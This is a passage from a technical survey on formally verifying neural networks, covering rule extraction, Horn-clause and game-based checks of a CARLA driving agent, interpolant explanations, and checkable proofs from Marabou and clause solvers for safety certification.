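3. For each of these rules, mark the samples that satisfy its condition, and learn a second tree that predicts the mark from the inputs. Each path ending in "true" gives a rule about inputs, such as "if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5, then class A".
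4. Pool the rules from all layers. To classify an input, let the matching rules vote, and use a default class if none matches.

Both trees learn from samples, so the rules can be wrong anywhere between them. *Fidelity* measures how often this happens on test data. It is the share of test inputs for which the rules give the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report these averages over five splits of the data, using the best setting they found for each task:

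| Task | Hidden neurons | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exclusive or" problem | 112 | 87 | 91.4% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 144 | 48 | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 144 | 30 | 89.4% |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 112 | 396 | 87.4% |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 248 | 1,485 | 94.6% |
| Recognising 26 letters | 192 | 1,219 | 55.7% |

Even the best rule set disagrees with its network on about 1 in 19 test inputs. For the letters, treating the inputs as an additional layer raised fidelity to 64.7 percent. The figure for tissue type is less impressive than it looks, because 91.3 percent of the samples belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be more accurate than using the extracted rules, which are correct for 88.9 percent of samples.

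These networks are tiny compared with an image-processing network. They also output classes, while the driving network's output determines a speed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave numerical outputs to future work, so anyone using ECLAIRE on the driving network would first have to divide the speeds into ranges.

### Driving as a game

Whether a car is safe depends on what other drivers do. Beyene and Sahu therefore model driving as a game between the car and the surrounding traffic, using a proof rule from *A Constraint-Based Approach to Solving Games on Infinite Graphs* (Beyene, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2014). In such games, two players, Adam and Eve, take turns changing the state of a system. In a *safety game*, Eve wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the driving game, Adam would be the traffic and Eve the car.

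Eve can win if there is a set of states, Inv, that meets three conditions:

- Inv contains every initial state.
- Every state in Inv is safe.
- For every move that Adam can make from a state in Inv, the resulting state is safe and Eve has a move that leads back into Inv.

Eve's strategy is to return to Inv each time. Conversely, Beyene and colleagues prove that if Eve can win, a suitable set exists, although the solver's language may have no formula for it.

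As an example, let g be the gap to the car in front. It starts at 2 metres and must never fall below 1. In each round, the car in front can shrink the gap by up to 1 metre, and the controller can then widen it by up to 1 metre:

```
Inv(g)                              ← g = 2
false                               ← Inv(g) ∧ g < 1
false                               ← Inv(g) ∧ g − 1 ≤ g′ ≤ g ∧ g′ < 1
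∃g″ (g′ ≤ g″ ≤ g′ + 1 ∧ Inv(g″))    ← Inv(g) ∧ g − 1 ≤ g′ ≤ g
```

The formula g ≥ 2 solves the clauses. The other car can reduce the gap to 1 metre at worst, which is still safe, and the controller can then add a metre.

The last line is not a constrained Horn clause, because its head says that a suitable g″ exists. Moving the controller's options into the body would give a proper clause with a different meaning:

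```
Inv(g″) ← Inv(g) ∧ g − 1 ≤ g′ ≤ g ∧ g′ ≤ g″ ≤ g′ + 1
```

This version requires every move by the controller to be safe, including doing nothing. The gap could then shrink to 0 in two rounds, so the clauses would have no solution. An ordinary clause can express "for every move", but a game also requires "there is a move".

E-HSF, described by Beyene, Popeea and Rybalchenko in *Solving Existentially Quantified Horn Clauses*, handles such heads by searching for a rule that picks the move. The user supplies a template with unknown numbers, for example g″ = g′ + t. E-HSF chooses a value for t, which turns the problem into ordinary Horn clauses, and passes these to an ordinary solver. If t = 0, that solver finds a derivation of false. E-HSF then turns the derivation into a constraint that excludes the failed choice and tries again, for instance with t = 1, which works.

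E-HSF's answer depends on the template. If the user allowed only g″ = g′, E-HSF would report an error even though the controller can win. A negative answer can therefore mean either that the property fails or that no winning strategy fits the template.

The 2014 paper's main test problem shows how much help a solver may need. A stepmother pours one unit of water per round into five buckets arranged in a circle, dividing it as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. For buckets that hold 3 units, the tool needed 3.2 seconds to find a repeating strategy for Cinderella: empty buckets 1 and 2, then 4 and 5, then 3 and 4. This empties each bucket at least once every three rounds, so none overflows. For buckets that hold 2 units, the tool needed nearly two minutes and a template that already contained most of the strategy. Beyene and Sahu mention no templates for the driving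 game, which has far more variables.

Better templates cannot remove the difficulty altogether, because games with infinitely many states are undecidable in general (*Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)*, 2023). Every solver for them therefore fails on some problems.

### The test in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving. The network comes from *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which describes the training of two agents. The "privileged" agent receives a map of its surroundings from the simulator, and the second agent learns to imitate it using only a camera.

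Beyene and Sahu describe their agent as camera-based, but they probably tested the privileged one. They say its network is a randomly initialised ResNet-18, a standard image-processing design, with three further layers and a size of 476.3 MB. Chen and colleagues used that design for the privileged agent and a pre-trained ResNet-34 for the camera agent. Beyene and Sahu also write that they placed a privileged agent in the simulator.

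The network's input is a map of 192 × 192 points with seven layers, about 258,000 values in all, showing roads, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and the three colours of traffic lights. The extracted rules use about 25 numbers, which give the position, speed and direction of the agent's car and of up to four vehicles in front of it within 4 metres. The network predicts points for the car to steer towards, and a separate calculation derives the desired speed from them. The rules predict only this speed.

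The property is collision avoidance. Beyene and Sahu tested four driving conditions:

| Scenario | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Verdict | Seconds | Seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight driving | 2,065 | 14.5 | unsat | 123 | 0.06 |
| One turn | 1,382 | 13.8 | sat | 574 | 0.42 |
| Several turns | 12,414 | 20.5 | unsat | 730 | 0.06 |
| Several turns with traffic | 5,661 | 17.4 | sat | 2,575 | 0.45 |

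The last column is calculated from their figures. The number of rules alone does not predict the solving time, since the largest rule set took less than a third as long to solve as the traffic rule set.

### What "sat" and "unsat" mean here

Beyene and Sahu do not explain their verdicts, "sat" and "unsat". By the usual convention for Horn clauses, "sat" means that the solver proved the property, and "unsat" means that the property fails for the rules. This reading is an inference, but the paper on E-HSF supports it, since the clauses in that paper are satisfiable exactly when the property holds.

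The times also fit this reading. The two "sat" results took about seven times as long per rule as the two "unsat" results, which makes sense if "sat" marks a proof, because a proof has to cover every rule that could apply and a refutation needs only one derivation. But four results are weak evidence, and the solver may have used the words with the opposite meanings.

The verdicts are odd under either reading. The first three tasks in the original benchmark, described in *CARLA* (2017), have no other moving vehicles or pedestrians, so all three should be safe. But the one-turn scenario has the opposite verdict to the other two. Either Beyene and Sahu added vehicles, or some verdicts result from a problem in the encoding or the solver.

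A proof of safety in traffic would also be surprising. Chen and colleagues tested the privileged agent, counting a serious collision or running out of time as failure. It completed 93 to 97 percent of the routes in regular traffic and 45 to 81 percent in dense traffic, depending on the town and weather. Those tests used different routes and a different definition of safety, so they do not directly contradict the verdict.

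### The formulas as printed

The safety condition has two parts. In words, it requires that

```
angle ≥ 60°  ∧  ¬(angle ≤ 15° ∧ distance ≤ desired speed)
```

An angle of at least 60° is never 15° or less, so the second part is true whenever the first is. The condition therefore reduces to angle ≥ 60°, and distance and speed have no effect. A vehicle half a metre away at 90° counts as safe, while one 4 metres away at 30° counts as unsafe, even if both are parked. Replacing "and" with "or" would not fix the formula, because the first part would then be redundant instead. If Beyene and Sahu ran the formula as printed, their verdicts are about an angle rather than collisions.

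The formula for the car's motion is also a problem. It computes the next position as

```
x′ = x + p·d
```

where p is the desired speed and d is the horizontal part of the direction. Both are variables, and linear arithmetic does not allow their product. The tool in the 2014 paper accepts only linear inequalities in its clauses. If the car always drives due east, d is 1 and the formula becomes linear, but this does not work for scenarios with turns. One could write a separate clause for each of a list of directions, with a margin for the directions in between. Angles and distances are not linear either, and Beyene and Sahu do not explain how they dealt with any of this.

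The model lets every other vehicle change each of its coordinates by up to r per time unit, where r is at most 5. If r is 5 metres, a vehicle within 4 metres can move to the exact position of the agent's car in one move, and no controller could prevent it. The traffic scenario can be proved safe only for smaller values of r, and Beyene and Sahu do not list those values.

### Does the verdict hold for the network?

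The argument for the method has four steps:

1. ReLU verifiers become slower as networks gain neurons.
2. Extracted rules avoid this cost.
3. The rules stand for the network.
4. The solver's verdict therefore holds for the network.

Beyene and Sahu base their claim about ReLU verifiers on a Reluplex timing, and newer tools have weakened that claim. The driving agent could still be too hard for these tools because it calculates the desired speed using division and distances between points, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. Beyene and Sahu did not run a ReLU verifier on the agent, so their times cannot show which approach is faster.

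With extracted rules, the solver does not have to reason about individual neurons, but extracting the rules takes time, and the published times cover only the solving. ECLAIRE needed about 49 minutes on a laptop for the MiniBooNE network, which has only 248 hidden neurons. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can extract exact rules from every ReLU network. Such an algorithm would make it possible to verify any network in polynomial time by extracting a list of linear rules and checking them one at a time.

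The argument fails at the claim that the rules represent the network. Beyene and Sahu report no fidelity figure, and perfect fidelity may not be possible with the variables they chose. For example, the network's map shows traffic lights, but the rules have no variable for them. The rules therefore give the same output for two situations that differ only in the colour of a light, although the network may brake in one and not in the other.

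High fidelity would not be enough either. The network that computes |x₁ − x₂| shows why. Suppose an extractor divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into four squares and records the range of outputs it finds in each. If the largest output among its samples is just under 0.9, it could produce these clauses:

```
P(x₁, x₂) ← 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
Y(y)      ← P(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ ≤ 0.5 ∧ x₂ ≤ 0.5 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5
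Y(y)      ← P(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ > 0.5 ∧ x₂ > 0.5 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5
Y(y)      ← P(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ ≤ 0.5 ∧ x₂ > 0.5 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.9
Y(y)      ← P(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ > 0.5 ∧ x₂ ≤ 0.5 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.9
false     ← Y(y) ∧ y > 0.9
```

The formula y ≤ 0.9 solves the clauses, so the solver returns "sat". But the network outputs 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, which violates the property.

The rules are wrong only near two corners of the input square, where the inputs differ by more than 0.9. These corners make up 1 percent of the area, so the rules' ranges contain the network's output for the other 99 percent of inputs. A test with 100 random inputs would miss both corners about 37 percent of the time and measure perfect fidelity. Because fidelity is an average over typical inputs, even a perfect score doesn't show that a safety property holds for every input.

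An "unsat" verdict can also be wrong about the network, because the rules may allow a collision that the network would avoid. Unlike a false proof, which gives no input to check, such a counterexample can be checked by recreating the scene in the simulator and running the network on it.

### How to make a proof about rules count

One remedy is to use rules that *over-approximate* the network, meaning each rule's range contains every output the network can give for the inputs that rule covers. A proof from such rules also holds for the network. In the example, changing 0.9 to 1 in the two faulty rules is enough. The clauses then prove y ≤ 1 and no longer prove the false claim y ≤ 0.9.

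A ReLU verifier can check whether a rule over-approximates the network. For the last rule in the example, it would search for an input with x₁ > 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.5 and y > 0.9. Throughout this square, x₁ is larger than x₂, so the phases of both neurons are fixed and the verifier finds the counterexample without splitting. Each rule covers only a small region of the inputs, so checking it is often easier than verifying the whole network. The checks are also independent, so many computers could share the 12,414 checks needed for the largest driving scenario.

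The idea of checking rules against a network is older than ReLU verifiers. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes validity interval analysis, which starts with ranges for a network's inputs and outputs and uses linear programming to narrow them layer by layer, forwards and backwards. If no values remain, the ranges are incompatible. To confirm a rule, one can combine its condition with the negation of its conclusion and show that no values remain.

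Someone also has to check that the rules cover every permitted input. In ordinary Horn clauses, an input that matches no rule produces no output, so it cannot contribute to a derivation of false, and the solver would treat the gap as safe.

Over-approximating rules do not work with the game rule as it stands. Suppose a network never widens the gap to the car in front, but its over-approximating rules allow it to add anything from 0 to 1 metre. The game rule requires only that some permitted move be safe, so the solver would add 1 metre and report a win, although the real car could hit the one in front after two rounds. This may affect the driving experiment, because Beyene and Sahu describe the car's desired speed as a "non-deterministic choice".

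The solution is to treat the car's moves like the traffic's and require safety for every move the rules allow. This gives ordinary Horn clauses, which can be solved without E-HSF or templates. Training has already fixed how the network chooses moves, so the solver should not choose them. The "there is a move" condition is instead useful for finding out whether any safe controller exists.

For some networks, the rules can be exact. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules extracts rules that are guaranteed to make the same prediction as the network on every input, provided that each input variable has a finite number of possible values. In one of their examples, a small network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The extracted rules say that it is ripe if it is red and either medium or big, which matches the network for all six combinations. Continuous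 inputs such as positions have to be sorted into bins first, and the guarantee then covers only a network that takes the bins as its input. The method can also require a lot of computation, because for a neuron with p inputs, each described by n rules, it may have to consider up to nᵖ combinations.

The driving rules are harder to check because they refer to positions, while the network takes a map as input. For the privileged agent, each check could include an exact description of how the simulator draws the map from the positions of vehicles, roads and lights. No such description exists for a camera image of a real street. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie et al., 2022) suggests using a second neural network as part of the specification. For example, the second network could recognise images that show a vehicle close ahead, and a verifier could then check that the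 driving network slows down for all of them, although the proof would depend on the second network recognising those images correctly.

A simpler option is to control the car with the rules instead of the network. A proof about the rules then applies directly, provided that the model of the car and the traffic is right. However, the rules can perform much worse than the network. On the letters task, the network was right 95 percent of the time and ECLAIRE's rules 55.7 percent. One could also keep the network but check the speed it outputs against the rules at every step, and use the rules' speed whenever the network's is outside the range they allow. The proof would then hold for the combined system without assuming anything about fidelity, as long as it covers every speed that the rules allow.

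## Clause solutions as explanations and as safety evidence

When a clause solver proves a property, it returns a formula for every unknown predicate. Beyene and Sahu suggest that such a formula can also describe which inputs belong to a class, and that the clauses can become part of the evidence that a safety certifier examines.

### Describing a class

Beyene and Sahu define an explanation of a class as a formula that holds for every input covered by an extracted rule for that class and fails for every input covered by an extracted rule for another class. This formula is the unknown predicate.

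Suppose that an extractor has produced four rules for a car, where g is the gap to the car in front in metres and s is the speed in metres per second. Two rules tell the car to brake, and two tell it to continue:

```
E(g, s) ← g ≤ 2 ∧ s ≥ 2              (brake)
E(g, s) ← g ≤ 4 ∧ s ≥ 4              (brake)
false   ← E(g, s) ∧ g > 2 ∧ s < 2    (continue)
false   ← E(g, s) ∧ g > 4 ∧ s < 4    (continue)
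```

The formula s ≥ g solves all four clauses because the speed is at least as large as the gap in both braking rules and smaller in both continuing rules. It is also simple to read as "brake if the car would cover the gap within one second."

Every solution E is an interpolant. Let A be the statement that some braking rule applies and B the statement that some continuing rule applies. The first two clauses ensure that E follows from A, and the last two ensure that E contradicts B. A and B use the same variables, so E uses only variables they share. An interpolant exists exactly when A and B contradict each other, that is, when no input matches rules for both classes. ECLAIRE lets overlapping rules vote, so its rules can violate this condition, and the clauses then have no solution.

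If a solution does exist, finding one takes no work, because A itself is a solution:

```
(g ≤ 2 ∧ s ≥ 2) ∨ (g ≤ 4 ∧ s ≥ 4)
```

This only repeats the list of braking rules. An explanation is useful if it is simpler than the list, but neither condition requires it to be. Beyene and Sahu do require a disjunction of conjunctions, but the list already has that form. Their largest driving scenario has 12,414 rules with about 20 conditions each, so a solver that returned the list would not help anyone. They do not include any explanation that a solver found.

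The two solutions also differ where no rule applies. At a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 3, the short formula gives braking as the action and the list does not. Neither result is evidence of what the network would do there.

### Explanations from the network's own weights

The second condition can refer to the network instead of the rules. The first then needs only a starting point, such as one sample input:

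```
E(x)  ← x = sample
false ← E(x) ∧ net(x, y) ∧ other(y)
```

Here net is the network's exact arithmetic, and other(y) means that a class other than the sample's has the highest score. Any solution describes a region around the sample in which the network always gives the same class.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues at the University of Lugano solve this problem without writing it as clauses in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025). The sample, the network and the statement "another class wins" contradict one another. They give this contradiction to OpenSMT, an SMT solver that computes interpolants, and use the interpolant as the explanation. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) had already applied a statistical method inspired by interpolants to the values in a hidden layer. The Lugano explanations are logical rather than statistical,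 so they hold for every input they cover.

Earlier logic-based methods restrict single inputs, either to a fixed value or to an interval. A small network from a survey by the Lugano group, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrates what this loses. It has three inputs between 0 and 4:

```
h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
score₁ = h₁ − 4h₂
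score₂ = −h₁ + 4h₂
```

The input (1, 1, 3) gets the scores 5 and −5 and so belongs to class 1. The survey gives the first three explanations below. The last row and the percentages follow from the network's formulas:

| Kind of explanation | Formula | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x₁ = 1 ∧ x₃ = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Intervals | x₁ ≥ 1 ∧ x₃ ≥ 3 | 19% |
| Relation between inputs | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
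| The whole class | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% |

The boundary of the class slopes through the input space, and no box can follow it.

Labbaf and colleagues tested three trained networks. These are the averages for one of their five interpolation algorithms:

| Task | Inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Inequalities per explanation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 |
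| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 46 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.42 |

The explanations depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. The most restrictive one relaxed no inputs, so its explanations covered little beyond the sample itself. The most permissive one produced an average of 67,331 inequalities for the digits.

Because even 51 inequalities are hard to read, Labbaf and colleagues removed every inequality the proof did not need. On the heart-attack risk network, using another of the algorithms, this cut the average from 51 inequalities to 3.8 but increased the time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. On the other two networks, the full reduction did not finish within the limit of two hours per dataset. Short formulas are so far available only for the heart-attack network, which has a single layer of 50 neurons.

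### Deeper networks and a second experiment with clauses

The 2025 method encodes the network directly and never finished on networks with more than four layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) extended it to image classifiers with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, under a time limit of 10 or 15 minutes per explanation.

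Both versions use the phases that the neurons have on the sample. In the less strict version, the solver tries these phases first but can still try the others. In the stricter version, the encoding fixes each neuron to its phase on the sample and adds the condition for that phase to the explanation. For the small network and the input (1, 1, 3), the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so the added conditions are 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, and no case splits on the neurons remain. Every input that meets both conditions belongs to class 1. These inputs make up 83 percent of all inputs, compared with 91 percent for the whole class.

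On the heart-attack networks, every explanation from the gentler version lay inside the corresponding one from the stricter version, although fixing the phases might be expected to give smaller regions. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler, convex constraints. The stricter version still had timeouts on deep MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A mixed version leaves a neuron free if its phase changes between the sample and a similar input with a different class. This version was usually the fastest or second fastest.

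The explanations can each take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for those of VeriX, a tool that explains by fixing inputs. The larger formulas are too long for anyone to read, so another program has to extract something a person can look at, such as a picture of how far each pixel of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds. This extraction takes a few seconds.

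The same paper contains a small experiment that solves for an unknown predicate over the layers:

```
Inv(x, 0)       ← x = sample
Inv(x′, ℓ + 1)  ← Inv(x, ℓ) ∧ layer(ℓ, x, x′)
false           ← Inv(x, L) ∧ other(x)
```

Kolárik and colleagues call this invariant synthesis, but their three conditions are effectively constrained Horn clauses. Their experiment is therefore of the same kind as the driving-simulator test, though it uses the networks' real weights. Their solver guesses bounds on single neurons and keeps those that pass the checks. On the medical networks, it mostly timed out with the full encoding and did much better with fixed phases. It always timed out on the image networks.

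The solver failed on an easy question. The first clause admits only one input, so running the network once shows that the clauses are satisfiable, and the neuron values from that run give a solution. Kolárik and colleagues describe the solver as a proof of concept that depends heavily on its templates, so its failures are weak evidence about how Spacer or Eldarica would perform. They do show that a solver can fail even when the clauses are satisfiable and the list of allowed formulas is short.

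### Extracted rules as evidence

Many industrial standards require developers to justify the claim that a system is safe. Developers support this claim with evidence, such as test reports and proofs, that an assessor can examine. In 2020 Beyene and Sahu proposed adding the rules extracted from a neural network to this evidence, and illustrated the idea on the MNIST digits. They made the same proposal for the clauses built from such rules in their later paper on the driving simulator.

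Rules are attractive because an assessor can read them and object to them, which is impossible with a matrix of weights. An assessor would quickly notice a rule that lets a car accelerate towards an obstacle. This works best when the inputs mean something to the reader, as gaps and speeds do. A condition on the brightness of one pixel out of 784 is hard to judge.

The main objection is that evidence about the rules is evidence about the network only if someone also proves that the rules over-approximate the network. Without that proof, the rules are still useful for finding faults, since a strange rule suggests an input on which to test the network.

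### Checking a clause solution

A verdict is stronger evidence if someone can check it without trusting the tool that produced it. This is easy with any tool when a property is violated, because one can run the network on the reported input. The tools differ in what they provide when a property holds.

A clause solver provides its formulas. To check them, one substitutes them for the unknown predicates and asks an SMT solver whether any clause can be false. For the |x₁ − x₂| network and the property y ≤ 1, the question about the output layer is whether some values satisfy

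```
h₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h₂ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ ∧ y > 1
```

The answer "unsatisfiable" confirms the clause. Three similar questions confirm the rest of the proof.

An ACAS Xu network has seven layers, so a solution would need only nine such checks. Each hidden layer has 50 neurons, and a check might have to split on many of them, but it would never have to combine the phases of different layers. But no published experiment has produced such a solution, and the size of the Lugano explanations suggests that its formulas could be very large.

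The organisers of the solver competition tried this kind of check in 2025. Ernst and colleagues passed the solutions from three clause solvers to three SMT solvers, and counted how many each one confirmed:

| Clause solver | Solutions | Confirmed by Princess | Confirmed by Z3 | Confirmed by cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldarica | 3,893 | 2,878 | 3,365 | 140 |
| Golem | 1,457 | 1,091 | 1,457 | 1,365 |
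| Theta | 653 | 563 | 615 | 641 |

A missing confirmation does not mean a solution is wrong, because the SMT solver may have run out of time or failed to read the file. The 140 for cvc5 probably reflects a technical problem, since Z3 confirmed most of the same solutions. Golem's result is the most encouraging because Z3 confirmed all its solutions. The organisers still have to agree on a format for checking the opposite verdict, in which the solver derives false.

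*PyCHC* (Becchi, Blicha and colleagues, 2026) turns such checks into a reusable Python framework, which sends clauses to different solvers and validates their answers with independent SMT solvers and proof checkers. The proof checkers are needed because the SMT solver that confirms a solution can itself have bugs. Becchi and colleagues ran the framework on the results of Eldarica, Golem and Spacer for competition benchmarks and found several issues across different versions of the tools. An assessor should therefore not accept a "satisfiable" answer from any of these three solvers without independent validation.

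### Proofs from ReLU verifiers

A ReLU verifier that reports "holds" usually gives no proof that can be checked. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Marabou that records a proof as a tree. Each branching point splits on the phase of a neuron, and each leaf lists the multipliers from Farkas' lemma that combine the linear constraints of that case into a contradiction. For the |x₁ − x₂| network, the leaf in which only the first neuron is active could contain the six multipliers, all equal to 1, used earlier to prove y ≤ 1.

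The checker walks through the tree, confirms that every split covers both phases, and computes the sums at the leaves. It is far simpler than the verifier because it doesn't search or divide.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu problems, of which Marabou proved 113. Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 each. The check failed at 77 leaves in 16 problems, probably because of rounding. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 cases in less than 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's verdicts on those problems.

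Isac and colleagues measured this low overhead with parts of Marabou's bound propagation switched off because they could not yet record proofs, and the proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing. The overhead relative to Marabou at full speed could be higher.

Proof size is a more basic limit. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to make proofs smaller. Besides the contradictions at the leaves, a proof can contain lemmas about bounds that the verifier tightened using the ReLUs, and each lemma needs its own proof.

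The checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it can make its own rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker calculates exactly, and they proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts a proof, the constraints have no solution.

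They tried it on two networks:

| Network | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou, solving (seconds) | Marabou's checker (seconds) | Imandra checker (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The times are averages per problem. Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou needed to find the proof, which is practical at this scale. But Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs of 5 MB or more, and they disabled the deductions that use the ReLUs to tighten bounds. Marabou needs those deductions for larger problems. The Imandra code can process them, but nobody has yet proved that part correct.

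Other verifiers are less far along. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, notes that the tool's clause learning already records how each conflict arises. The paper predicts that NeuralSAT could therefore produce proofs with minimal overhead, but does not measure this. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean. An outside solver supplies bounds for a network, and Lean recomputes or checks them. The theorem is about the same description of the network that the software executes, so no separate translation can introduce an error.

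The competition does little to reward this work because, under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, an unsupported "holds" counts as much as one with a checked proof. Marabou, which has the most developed proof production, was not among the 13 entrants in 2026.

### What a certifier could use today

The available results differ in what an assessor still has to trust:

| Result | What the assessor can check | What remains a matter of trust |
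|---|---|---|
| Any tool finds a violation | Run the network on the input | Whether the input can occur in practice |
| A ReLU verifier reports "holds" without a proof | Nothing directly; a second verifier can repeat the work | The whole verifier |
| Marabou reports "holds" with a proof | The proof tree, in C++ or Imandra | The translation of the network into constraints |
| A clause solver returns a solution | Each clause, with an SMT solver | The translation into clauses, and the SMT solver |
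| A solver proves a property of extracted rules | The same check, applied to the rules | That the rules match the network |

For a network with up to a few hundred ReLUs, a proof from Marabou is the best evidence available. Marabou's own checker has handled the ACAS Xu networks, with their 300 ReLUs, and the verified checker has handled 137 ReLUs. For larger networks, an assessor has to rely on verdicts without proofs from tools such as α,β-CROWN. Agreement between two independently written verifiers makes a shared bug less likely, but many verifiers use the same techniques and the same rounded arithmetic. In every case, the developer must separately account for rounding in the deployed code.

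Clause solutions are most useful as evidence about the loop around a network. In the crosswind example, where a ReLU verifier checks the condition on the network, an engineer can read the invariant for the car, and an SMT solver can confirm it in a few small queries. The assessor would then have to check a proof tree for the network and a solution for the loop, and make sure that both state the condition on the network in exactly the same way.
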